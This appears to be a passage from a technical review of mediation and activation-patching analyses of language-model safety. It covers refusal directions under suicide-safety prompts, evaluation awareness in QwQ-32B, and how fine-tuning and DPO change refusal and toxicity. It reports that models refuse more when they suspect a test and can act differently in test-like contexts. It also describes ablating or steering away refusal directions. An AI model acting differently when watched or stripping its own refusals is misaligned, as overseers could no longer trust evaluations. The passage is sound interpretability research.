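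The direction matters more for explicit refusals than for evasive ones. Guidance cut explicit refusals from 19.7% to zero. Subtracting $g$ under the plain prompt cut them to 3.7%, and adding $g$ under guidance raised them to 7.3%, so the mediated shares are 81% and 37%. For evasive refusals, meaning referrals and generic sympathy, the shares are only 29% and 11%. Ablating the direction cut explicit refusals to 0.5%, but 18.6% of replies still counted as refusals of some kind.

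The results for risk are quite different. Guidance made risky replies much rarer, but moving the projection without guidance made them more common. With guidance, restoring the projection raised the rate of risky replies by only 0.8 points, or about five posts. The total indirect effect is 2% of the total effect. The pure indirect effect has the opposite sign from the total effect, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless share of −30%. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, does not calculate a proportion when effects differ in sign.

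One reason for the contrast is that guidance changes the content of the model's replies once it engages. The risk of suicide or self-harm was named in 49.8% of Phi's plain replies and 50.0% after subtracting $g$, but in 100% of its guided replies. Adding $g$ back to the guided model only lowered this to 99.8%, so nearly all the restored refusals must also have named the risk. The protocol's ban on general advice and its length limit probably help too, since a short reply leaves less room for inaccurate information.

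A developer who replaced the protocol with steering would therefore get a model that refuses less than half as often and gives risky replies more often. Full ablation is worse, with 71.4% of replies risky. Some of the added risk may come from disturbing the activations at all, because a random shift in the plain runs also raised the share of risky replies to 50.0%. But neither intervention on the refusal direction reproduced any of the protocol's safety gain.

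Goel and colleagues suggest that recognising risk and writing a suitable reply may be separate processes. In an exploratory analysis of 20 inattentive replies from three smaller models, they found features related to distress or suicide risk alongside features for hedging, apology and generic support. This fits their suggestion, but the analysis is descriptive and doesn't show which features caused the replies.

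### A different pattern in Llama

In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting $g$ from the plain runs cut refusals of the Reddit posts from 34.0% to 14.9%, much as in Phi. Adding $g$ back under guidance left refusals at 0.5%. By the same calculation as before, the pure indirect effect is 57% of the total effect and the total indirect effect is zero.

Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that the direction carries more than half of the effect, while the second test alone would lead them to conclude that it carries none. Lowering the projection can reduce Llama's refusals, but the other changes that guidance makes are enough to produce the effect without it. This resembles the redundancy of the name-mover head L9H9 in GPT-2.

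The team also reports that random shifts reduced Llama's refusals about as much as the refusal direction did, but this holds only for explicit refusals, which fell from 18.6% to 7.7% with a random shift and to 6.2% with $g$. The rate of all refusals fell only to 31.7% with the random shift, compared with 14.9% with $g$. The random shift seems mostly to have turned explicit refusals into evasive replies. The refusal direction therefore has some specific effect in Llama, but counting only explicit refusals would hide it.

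Despite the failure to restore refusals, the direction could still cause Llama to refuse if enough of it was added. In a separate test that used 200 Reddit posts and included the guidance, adding half of the original difference in means left refusals at 0.5%, and adding three quarters raised them to 23.0%.

Risk followed the same pattern in Llama as in Phi. Guidance cut risky replies from 48.2% to 2.8%. Subtracting $g$ without guidance raised them to 57.5%, and adding it back with guidance left them at 2.1%.

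### More refusals than without guidance

On SH-Detection, adding $g$ back to Phi's guided runs produced more refusals than the plain prompt did:

| Run | Refusals | Risky replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.4% | 35.3% |
| Plain prompt, minus $g$ | 16.3% | 44.4% |
| Guided prompt, plus $g$ | 47.0% | 9.6% |
| Guided prompt | 18.5% | 4.8% |

The total effect on refusals is −18.9 points. The pure indirect effect is −21.1 points and the total indirect effect is −28.5, or 112% and 151% of the total effect. The pure direct effect is +9.6 points, which, taken literally, means the protocol would make Phi refuse more often if it didn't also lower the projection. X-Sensitive shows the same pattern, with refusals at 39.9% under the plain prompt and 52.9% under guidance plus $g$.

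The protocol could have such an effect. It includes a reminder that the model is no substitute for a clinician, and without labels the model must assess the risk itself. But Phi's guided runs on this dataset were also sensitive to arbitrary disturbances, as a random shift lowered refusals from 18.5% to 6.5%. In another test on 200 of these posts, the team added a quarter of the original difference in means to guided runs. Refusals rose from 11.5% to 49.5%, and degenerate outputs, such as those with heavily repeated words, rose from 2.0% to 16.5%. The 47.0% may therefore partly reflect activations that the model never normally produces, which would violate consistency.

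The projection also accounts for slightly more of the safety gain here than on Reddit. The total indirect effect on risk is −4.8 of the −30.5 points, or 16%. Even so, guidance with the projection restored produced far fewer risky replies than the plain prompt.

### An average shift at one layer

All these decompositions treat the shifted runs as the crossed cells, although $g$ is an average shift, not each post's own. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows how an average shift can fail in individual cases. Across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, adding an average difference between activations usually moved a model's answers the intended way on average, but moved about a third of individual answers the wrong way. Braun's thesis attributes this mainly to differences in the direction of the individual shifts,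 not their size.

Goel and colleagues had already recorded each post's projection at the last token of both prompts, so they could have patched individual values there without new recordings. A further problem is that they measured projections at this token but applied $g$ at every token. In guided runs, this also changed the protocol's tokens, which have no counterpart in the plain prompt.

The shift was also applied at only one layer, so later layers could change the projection again. The same direction may also mean different things at different layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, computed a direction for self-harm content at each layer of four models, using posts from SH-Detection and X-Sensitive. Average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between directions in neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between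 those in the first and last thirds of a network. The refusal direction may rotate less across layers, but an effect that does not pass through one vector at layer 16 could still pass through a related vector at a later layer.

The choice of layer may also have favoured the result. For Phi, the team used how well directions predicted refusals of suicidal-ideation posts in choosing layer 16. They therefore repeated the Reddit test at layer 21, which they chose using only general harmful and harmless instructions:

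| Run at layer 21 | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, minus $g$ | 18.7% | 24.0% |
| Guided prompt, plus $g$ | 8.2% | 2.0% |

The refusal shares fall to 49% and 19%. The pure indirect effect is also less specific, because the random shift produced about two thirds of the reduction. The increase under guidance was more specific, since the random shift barely changed the guided rate of 1.7%. As at layer 16, none of the protocol's safety gain went through the direction. Subtracting $g$ raised risky replies to 50.5%, and adding it back under guidance left them at 2.5%.

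### Posts chosen by an earlier refusal

The intervention tests used every post that the model had refused with the plain prompt, plus an equal number that it had answered. For Phi, this gave 646 Reddit posts, half of which it had refused. When the team ran the same prompt again for comparison, Phi refused only 35.3% of them.

This is probably because replies vary between runs. Selecting posts by their first result includes some that the model refused only by chance, and the model answers many of those the second time. The team was right to compare the interventions with the second run, because using the first would have inflated the total effect from 33.6 to 48.3 points.

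Fresh runs don't make the subset typical, however. Among all the Reddit posts, guidance with labels reduced Phi's refusals by 20.8 points, and the direction may account for a different share of that effect than it does in the subset. The selection also excludes the six models that rarely refused, some of which gave risky replies more often than Phi did.

### What the judge measured

Both outcomes depend on GPT-5-nano's judgments. The *RubRIX* paper found that the judge agreed with the researchers' consensus in 133 of 150 caregiving cases (88.67%), but warned that the rubric might need substantial changes for other settings. The adapted rubric therefore needs its own validation.

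Language models can judge such replies well under some conditions. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared a model's ratings of simulated conversations with clinicians' ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. That study used a different rubric and other judge models, so it supports using a model as a judge more than it supports the scores in this case.

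The risk score is also a count of problems, not weighted by severity. Missing a sign of suicidal intent and failing to hedge an uncertain statement each count as one flagged item. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), a related study of caregiving, warns against reading the score as a clinical risk score.

The rubric and the protocol also overlap. The rubric penalises replies that miss signs of suicide risk or fail to defer to professionals, and the protocol includes instructions to address the risk and point to human help. Guided replies therefore score well partly because they follow their instructions. The large direct effect on rubric scores is real, but it doesn't show that people in crisis would benefit as much.

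The team did not correct the intervention tests for the number of comparisons and gave the percentages of risky replies without significance tests. The main table alone contains 96 comparisons for the other outcomes, so about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if no intervention had any effect. Phi's main changes in refusals each had a p-value below 0.001, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker results, such as some of the smaller changes in Llama, deserve more caution.

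## When the generated text is a second mediator

After Goel and colleagues shifted Phi's activations, the model generated a whole reply, with each word depending on the ones before it. An intervention that changes the first few words of a reply therefore also affects everything the model computes afterward. For example, a reply that opens with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" usually doesn't.

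A safety prompt can change the opening of the generated text, the opening can change the projection at later tokens, and both the opening and the later projection can change the outcome. The text is therefore a second mediator, and the opening is a prompt-affected confounder of the later projection's effect on the outcome.

### Earlier words as a confounder

Suppose a prompt raises the share of replies that open with "Sorry" from 20% to 80%, and the rest open with "Sure". With or without the prompt, the model refuses in 90% of replies that open with "Sorry" and 10% of those that open with "Sure", so refusals rise from 26% to 74%. The projection onto the direction, measured halfway through the reply, is also high in 90% of "Sorry" replies and 10% of "Sure" replies, but it has no effect on refusal.

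A researcher who recorded this later projection and applied the mediation formula would attribute about 26 of the 48 points to it, although its true share is zero. The error arises because replies that open with "Sorry" have both higher projections and more refusals.

Comparing only replies with the same opening would fix the error here. But if the later projection did affect refusal, that comparison would miss the part of the effect that runs from the prompt through the opening and then the projection to refusal. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same dilemma in a leukaemia study. The opening is a recanting witness, like pneumonia in the AZT example.

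Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure a mediator at every clinic visit. *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* (Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effect that passes through the whole series of measurements in a cardiovascular trial. The analysis had to allow for patients who died before a measurement. A similar difficulty arises when a reply ends before the token a researcher wants to examine.

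Patching avoids the confounding because the researcher sets the projection. The researcher still has to decide what happens to the generated text, and that decision determines which effect the experiment measures.

### First token, forced text or free generation

In the same example, suppose the prompt changes the opening only by raising the projection at the last input token. Patching that projection back to its unprompted value, with the prompt present, gives three different results:

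| Design | Outcome | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the first token | Whether the reply opens with "Sorry" | 60 points |
| Force the same opening in every run | Whether the reply refuses | 0 points |
| Let the model write freely | Whether the reply refuses | 48 points |

All three are correct. The projection affects refusal only by changing the opening, so forcing the opening blocks its entire effect.

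Scoring the first token is the cleanest design, because the model hasn't written anything yet and the token's probabilities can be read without sampling. But a response that opens with an apology isn't always a refusal, and in models that reason in writing before they answer, the first token may carry almost no information about the answer.

A researcher who wants to exclude written reasoning also has to prevent it, because a model asked for a short answer may still reason in writing. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of written reasoning against two kinds of direct answer. They got the first kind by asking for the answer alone, and the second by supplying the opening words and stopping the model almost immediately. The most accurate of 36 models gained 2.7 points from written reasoning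 when compared with the first kind of answer, and 16.0 points when compared with the second.

Forcing the text makes it possible to measure how much of an effect the text carries. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Their two effects are the averages of

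$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \ \text{ (direct)}, \qquad p(x, c_h) - p(x, c) \ \text{ (indirect)}.$$

These are the pure direct and pure indirect effects, with the written reasoning as the mediator. When the team looked at reasoning that never mentioned the hint, the indirect effect of the professor hint was still distinguishable from zero in all three main models on all three question sets. Text can therefore carry an influence that it doesn't mention. However, *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) patched activations at the reasoning tokens and found that, in some cases, plausible reasoning had almost no influence on the answer.

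In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that a model had written with a hint and gave its opening sentences to the model without the hint. They varied how many sentences they included and sampled 100 continuations each time. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they included more sentences. The same experiment would work for a safety prompt. The model would start a reply with the prompt and continue it with the prompt removed.

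Forced text may be something the model would hardly ever write under the new conditions. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulates a chain in which a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. If a researcher changes the earlier step and holds the later one at its original value, the chain would produce that combination only one time in ten. Macar and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch matters in practice when they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into models' reasoning about blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had effects near zero, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. A small effect with forced text could therefore mean that the text was out of place.

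Free generation with the intervention held on is closest to how people use models, and it includes all the effects that pass through the generated text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this design for steering, adding the same vector at every token. Patching is harder because token 50 of one reply has no counterpart in a different reply. One solution is to run a second copy of the model without the safety prompt, feed it each token the first copy writes, and transfer its projection to the first copy at every step. The projection then depends on the prompt only through the text.

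### Sampling noise and shared seeds

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ without any intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed this noise with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and included a run with a steering strength of zero as a check. Greedy decoding yields only one reply per query, which may not be typical and isn't always repeatable. Mahale cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt produced 80 different texts, because the numerical results depended on the server's load. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, so a check on the first few words would have missed the differences.

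The alternative is to sample each query repeatedly and treat its outcome as a probability. Estimating that probability precisely takes many runs. With 100 samples, a refusal rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

Starting both runs from the same random seed can reduce the number needed. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, did this to compare different models. If $R$ and $R'$ are the two scores, then

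$$\text{Var}(R - R')_{\text{separate seeds}} = \text{Var}(R - R')_{\text{shared seed}} + 2\,\text{Cov}(R, R')_{\text{shared seed}}.$$

Sharing a seed doesn't change the average difference between the two scores, but it makes the estimate of that difference less noisy whenever the scores tend to rise and fall together. With a shared seed, the team needed up to 75% fewer samples. Patched and unpatched runs use the same weights, so sharing a seed should also reduce the noise when comparing them, at least until their texts diverge.

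After that, the same random numbers apply to different choices. In one of Mahale's simulations, two sets of token probabilities overlapped by 82%, but using a shared random number selected the same token only 41% of the time. A better way of pairing the choices raised this to 82%. The simulation used an artificial vocabulary of 32 tokens, not a language model, and the figures changed considerably with the set-up.

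### Evaluation awareness and refusal

Some reasoning models write remarks such as "this may be a test" before they answer, and they refuse harmful requests more often when they do. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this awareness causes the refusals, safety tests make models look safer than they are in ordinary use. Earlier studies steered models away from an "awareness" direction, and refusals fell. But that direction may overlap with the refusal direction, so steering could lower refusals even if awareness has no effect on them.

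Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these possibilities by intervening on neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. A neuron is one of the 27,648 numbers that an MLP computes at each token before compressing them into an update to the residual stream. Neuron $j$ contributes $a_j w_j$ to that update, where the activation $a_j$ depends on the input and the vector $w_j$ is fixed in the model's weights. This vector can point partly along several meaningful directions.

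The team looked for neurons whose activations differed most between sentences that voiced suspicion of a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Holding those neurons at their average value from the other sentences nearly eliminated the suspicious remarks, and refusals fell too. Holding random neurons fixed had little effect on the remarks. The fall in refusals could have come about in three ways:

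1. The reasoning no longer mentions a test, and the model reads that reasoning before it answers.
2. The model may represent that it is being tested without writing so, and the intervention weakens this unwritten awareness.
3. The neurons themselves contribute to the refusal direction, and the intervention changes that contribution.

Missing text can't fully explain the drop in refusals. The team looked at about 400 questions per seed where the reasoning mentioned no test with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons fixed lowered them to 54.5%.

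They also forced the text, keeping 108 pieces of reasoning up to the end of the first sentence that mentioned a test and intervening only on what followed. Refusals fell by at most 2.2 points. But the model refused more than 93% of these requests anyway, so a single remark about testing may have been enough to make it refuse, or it may have refused these requests regardless. The team rightly gives this experiment less weight.

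### Keeping the refusal component

To isolate the neurons' contribution to the refusal direction, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention without letting it change that contribution. Let $o$ be an MLP's normal output, $\Delta$ the change that results from holding the neurons fixed, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction at that layer. The new output is

$$u = o + \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r.$$

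The last term subtracts the part of the change along $\hat r$. The rest of the change is perpendicular to $\hat r$, so $\hat r \cdot u = \hat r \cdot o$.

For example, if the direction is again (0.6, 0.8), the normal output is (5, 0) and the change is (−3, 1), the plain intervention gives (2, 1) and lowers the projection from 3 to 2. The change has a projection of −1, so subtracting its component along the direction leaves (−2.4, 1.8). The output becomes (2.6, 1.8), and its projection is 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3, as before.

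Unlike patching, this method uses no values from a recorded run. At each token, it uses the refusal component that the MLP would have produced from its current input, which already reflects the intervention at earlier layers and any change in the text. Attention can also still change the model's projection onto the refusal direction. The method therefore preserves what these MLPs add along that direction but doesn't hold the projection at its original value.

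### How the fall in refusals divides

The team ran 440 potentially unsafe requests with three seeds each under three conditions: no intervention (A), the plain intervention (B) and the version that keeps the refusal component (C). With 10,000 neurons, the refusal rates were 59.7% in A, 54.0% in B and 57.3% in C.

In mediation terms, the treatment is holding the neurons fixed, and the mediator is their contribution to the refusal direction. A and B are the ordinary cells $Y(0,M(0))$ and $Y(1,M(1))$, and C approximates $Y(1,M(0))$. B − C is therefore the total indirect effect, −3.3 points, and C − A is the pure direct effect, −2.4 points. Feng and colleagues don't report the fourth cell, in which only the refusal component would change, so the pure indirect effect and the interaction are unknown.

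They then split C − A according to whether the reasoning in condition A had mentioned a test. The shares of the total fall, with 95% intervals, were:

| Neurons held fixed | Fall in refusals | Runs that mentioned a test | Runs that did not | Contribution to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
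| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The removed text accounts for 4–10% of the fall, the contribution to the refusal direction for 48–57%, and everything else for 39–47%. The refusal direction's share is reasonably well supported with 10,000 or more neurons, but it depends on the choice of direction. When the team used one direction from layer 44 throughout, that share was 35% and 55% for the two larger sets of neurons.

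The share of the effect attributed to the text is an upper bound, because the intervention also weakened awareness that the model did not write down in the runs where it mentioned a test. The share is small partly because the model mentioned a test in only 108 of the 1,320 runs. Text could account for more of the effect on requests that more often make the model suspect a test.

Feng and colleagues also treat the 39–47% as an upper bound on unwritten awareness. That bound holds for the runs that didn't mention a test, but unwritten awareness in the other runs is counted in the text share. A safer limit for its total contribution is the sum of the two shares, 43–52%. Both limits assume that none of the other changes raised refusals, since an increase from one source would offset part of a decrease from another.

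### Why the remainder does not measure awareness

The remainder covers every effect of the intervention that the other two terms leave out. Experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, and the neurons may contribute to directions that the team did not preserve. The neurons may also affect how the model represents danger, rules or the user's intentions.

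Feng and colleagues found that the intervention weakened an internal signal of being tested. They built a probe, a direction that separates testing texts from deployment texts, and it ranked a testing text above a deployment text about 81% of the time. On sentences that mentioned a test, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the probe's score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. On the requests alone, before any reasoning, the drops were much closer, at 1.98 and 1.07. These results show that the signal changed, but not that the change affected refusals.

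It's also unclear how well such probes measure awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate evaluation from ordinary use in six models. But across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and how clearly the model wrote that it was being tested was below 0.19 in absolute value. Awareness may also not be a single variable. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than as a test of safety.

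A model's awareness that it is being tested could still matter when the model doesn't write it down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in contexts that looked like tests. After every detected mention of a test was removed from the reasoning, the gap in use of that style between test-like and ordinary contexts was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. This shows that behaviour can depend on the context without any written sign of it. It doesn't show how often this happens with refusals, because these models were deliberately trained to behave differently in the two contexts.

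### When one vector changes two things

Feng and colleagues also steered QwQ-32B with an awareness vector of the kind earlier studies had used. On a set of harmful tasks for models with tools, steering lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but mentions of a test fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Holding 10,000 neurons fixed gave almost the same refusal rate as steering, 22.3%, but cut mentions to 1.5%. Holding 1,000 neurons fixed also greatly reduced mentions but left refusals near their normal level.

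Written awareness and refusal can therefore change largely independently of each other. Results from the steering vector alone can't establish that less awareness caused fewer refusals, because the vector is a common cause of both changes, and we would expect both to fall even if awareness had no effect on refusal. The same applies to any vector that changes both a model's awareness and its safety. A researcher who suspects a particular side route can remove that component from the change and rerun the model to see how much of the behaviour comes back.

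## When the change is to training or to the pipeline

Developers also make models safer by training them further. Researchers often explain the result as they do for a prompt, by saying that training moved the activations along a direction. To test this, let $t = 0$ be the original model and $t = 1$ the trained one. Both models receive the same input, so every token in one has an exact counterpart in the other. A researcher can record the projection in one model and insert it into the other, which *Weight Patching* (2026) calls cross-model activation patching.

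Training changes the later layers as well as the projection, so a patch puts one model's activations into a model with different later layers. Suppose the refusal score is the projection multiplied by a weight in a later layer. Training raises the projection from 2 to 4 and the weight from 1 to 2, so the score rises from 2 to 8. Putting the trained projection into the original model gives a score of 4 × 1 = 4, so the pure indirect effect is 4 − 2 = 2. Putting the original projection into the trained model gives a score of 2 × 2 = 4, so the total indirect effect is 8 − 4 = 4. These effects are 33% and 67% of the total change of 6, even though the whole change involves the refusal direction. The direct effect of training therefore includes any change in how strongly later layers respond to the direction.

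Training could also leave the projection unchanged and alter only the model's response to it, and both indirect effects would then be zero. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe something close to this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 0% to 59.6%. They decoded the activations at each layer into scores for the next token. Scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for compliant openings now rose earlier and higher.

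Guo and colleagues also copied whole activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Doing this after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin, but this is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a patch so late nearly reproduces the safe model's output regardless of what caused the loss. Patches at earlier layers are more informative. They restored less of the margin, which suggests that the fine-tuned later layers no longer process the safe model's activations as they used to, although those layers could also still use information from the unpatched tokens.

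### One direction in two models

Unlike patching within one model, cross-model patching assumes that the direction means the same thing in both models. If refusal depends on the first entry of the activation in the original model and on the second entry in the trained one, patching the first entry transfers no refusal behavior, even though each model has a single refusal direction.

One check is to compute the direction separately in each model and compare the two. A stricter one is to use each model's direction to intervene on the other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did both with Llama-3.1-8B in three versions: the base model, an intermediate version trained on example conversations, and the finished instruct model. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. In the instruct model, the three directions had these effects:

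| Direction | Refusal of harmful requests after ablation | Refusal of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| Intermediate model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

Someone who patched the base model's direction between these models would probably find almost no mediated effect and could wrongly conclude that training doesn't work through refusal. Part of the problem may be that the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Ablating its own direction lowered that only to 17%, so the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions may not have captured refusal.

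Other directions still work after training. In the same study, the base model's direction for whether a statement is true steered the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that the base model's refusal direction works better in a fine-tuned model than the fine-tuned model's own. There seems to be no general rule, so each pair of models needs its own test. If the two directions differ but both matter, the researcher can patch both at once.

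The scale of the activations must match too. If training doubles the length of every activation, a projection of 4 in the trained model corresponds to 2 in the original. Comparing projections on queries that both models answer the same way would help reveal a change in scale.

Researchers can try to avoid these problems by taking the directions from the difference between the two models' activations. This can work well, as *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows in a study that is not about safety. Patching a few measured difference directions raised the original model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%, while patching a plane that the researchers had expected to matter raised it only to 37.3%. But directions chosen because training changed them should be expected to carry much of training's effect, and a high share of that effect doesn't show what the directions represent.

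### Toxic neurons and preference training

The best-documented dispute about how safety training works concerns direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They first trained a probe, a direction that separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then looked for "toxic neurons", the MLP neurons whose fixed output vectors align most closely with the probe.

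DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It barely changed the weights, including those of the toxic neurons, but those neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that keeps the activations out of the region where the toxic neurons switch on.

As evidence, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO model, and toxicity returned to 0.458. So these neurons can still produce toxic text after DPO. But a tenfold increase may go far beyond reversing what DPO did to them. Like strong steering, it tests what the neurons can do and doesn't show how much of DPO's effect came from reducing their activity.

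Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that by patching. They took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe, set them in the original model to their average activations after DPO, and measured toxicity again. In GPT-2 Medium, the score was 0.545 originally, 0.210 after DPO and 0.465 with the patch. (These scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so they aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.) The share of DPO's effect that the patch reproduced is

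$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} \approx 24\%.$$

The share was smaller in the three larger models. The last two columns of this table show what happened when the team patched a much larger set of neurons, in four groups:

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share | Four groups patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 121.2% |
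| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 116.8% |

The low shares for the 256 neurons are strong evidence that quieting a few toxic neurons is not enough to explain DPO's effect. But the patches went into the original model, so they estimate only the pure indirect effect. The toxic neurons could matter more once DPO's other changes are in place, and testing that would require the reverse patch, from the original model into the DPO model.

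The other limit is that Yang and colleagues patched each neuron to a constant value, its mean over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and DPO halves the 10 to 5. The mean after DPO is 0.5. Patching in that mean gives the neuron an activation of 0.5 instead of 5 on the prompt where it is active, which exaggerates DPO's effect there, and 0.5 instead of 0 on the others. Patching in the original model's means would show how much of the change comes from holding the neurons constant. The averages also include generated text, so a toxic neuron may be less active after DPO partly because the model has already written something milder.

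### Why a share can reach 121%

The four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the projection of its output vector onto the probe. It can fall because a neuron that points toward toxicity becomes less active, or because one that points away from toxicity becomes more active. Activations can also be slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the contribution, so each group combines one orientation of the output vector with one sign of the activation. In GPT-2 Medium, the four groups contain 57,501 of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons.

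Yang and colleagues added the groups one at a time. Patching the roughly 4,000 neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activations lowered the score to 0.407, a drop equal to 41% of DPO's effect. Adding about 29,000 neurons that point away from toxicity and have negative activations lowered it to 0.216, or 98% of the effect. Adding the other two groups raised the share above 100%.

The excess comes from how the team chose the neurons. DPO increased the toxicity that the remaining neurons write, and the patch left those increases out. Suppose training lowers toxicity by 1 through each of six neurons and raises it by 1 through each of four others. The total effect is a fall of 2, but patching only the first six gives a fall of 6, or 300% of the total effect.

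In GPT-2 Medium, the four groups lowered toxicity by 0.406, but DPO lowered it by only 0.335 overall, so the rest of DPO's effect must have raised it by 0.071. This remainder combines the pure direct effect with the interaction. Patching only the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO raised toxicity, which supports the explanation that DPO acts through opposing routes. Without the reverse patch, it is unclear how much of the 0.071 comes from opposition and how much from interaction.

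The same selection makes the other high shares less impressive. If training shifted thousands of neurons at random and had no overall effect on toxicity, about half of the neurons would still write less toxicity afterward, and patching only those would probably make the model less toxic. Applying the same procedure to a model fine-tuned on neutral text would show how much of the reduction comes from the selection alone.

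The patches also replaced each neuron's whole output, not just its component along the probe, so they don't show that the toxicity direction mediates the effect. To show that, a researcher would have to patch only the component along the probe. The patches do support the view that DPO works through small shifts in many neurons, and *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds that DPO's changes are small and diffuse.

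### Patching in both directions

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) treated the cache of keys and values as the mediator. This cache stores the information about earlier tokens that attention reads when the model generates a new one. They trained three models on 12 behaviours, then patched the cache in both directions, so that the base model generated answers using the fine-tuned model's cache and the fine-tuned model generated answers using the base model's.

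The results differed by type of behaviour. Training a model to refuse even harmless requests worked largely through the cache. The base model began to refuse when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when given the base model's cache, so both indirect effects were large. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format depended mostly on the weights used to generate the answer. In Llama, training to reason step by step showed redundancy. The fine-tuned model's cache was enough to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model also kept the behaviour without that cache.

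Loos and Eberle suggest that this light form of fine-tuning, which adds small updates to frozen weights, may act like "learned steering" written into the prompt's representations. That is encouraging for anyone looking for a direction, but the cache is a far larger mediator than one projection. Dependence on the cache also seemed to weaken at higher learning rates or when they trained all the weights.

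### Shifts that accompany a behaviour and shifts that cause it

Many papers on fine-tuning measure a shift along a direction and a change in behaviour, and report that the two occur together. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that the refusal direction itself drifts during instruction training, and that constraining the drift reduces the loss of safety. Blocking a shift in this way is better evidence than a correlation. It tests whether training can produce the behaviour without that shift, possibly by another route, whereas patching tests which route the finished model uses.

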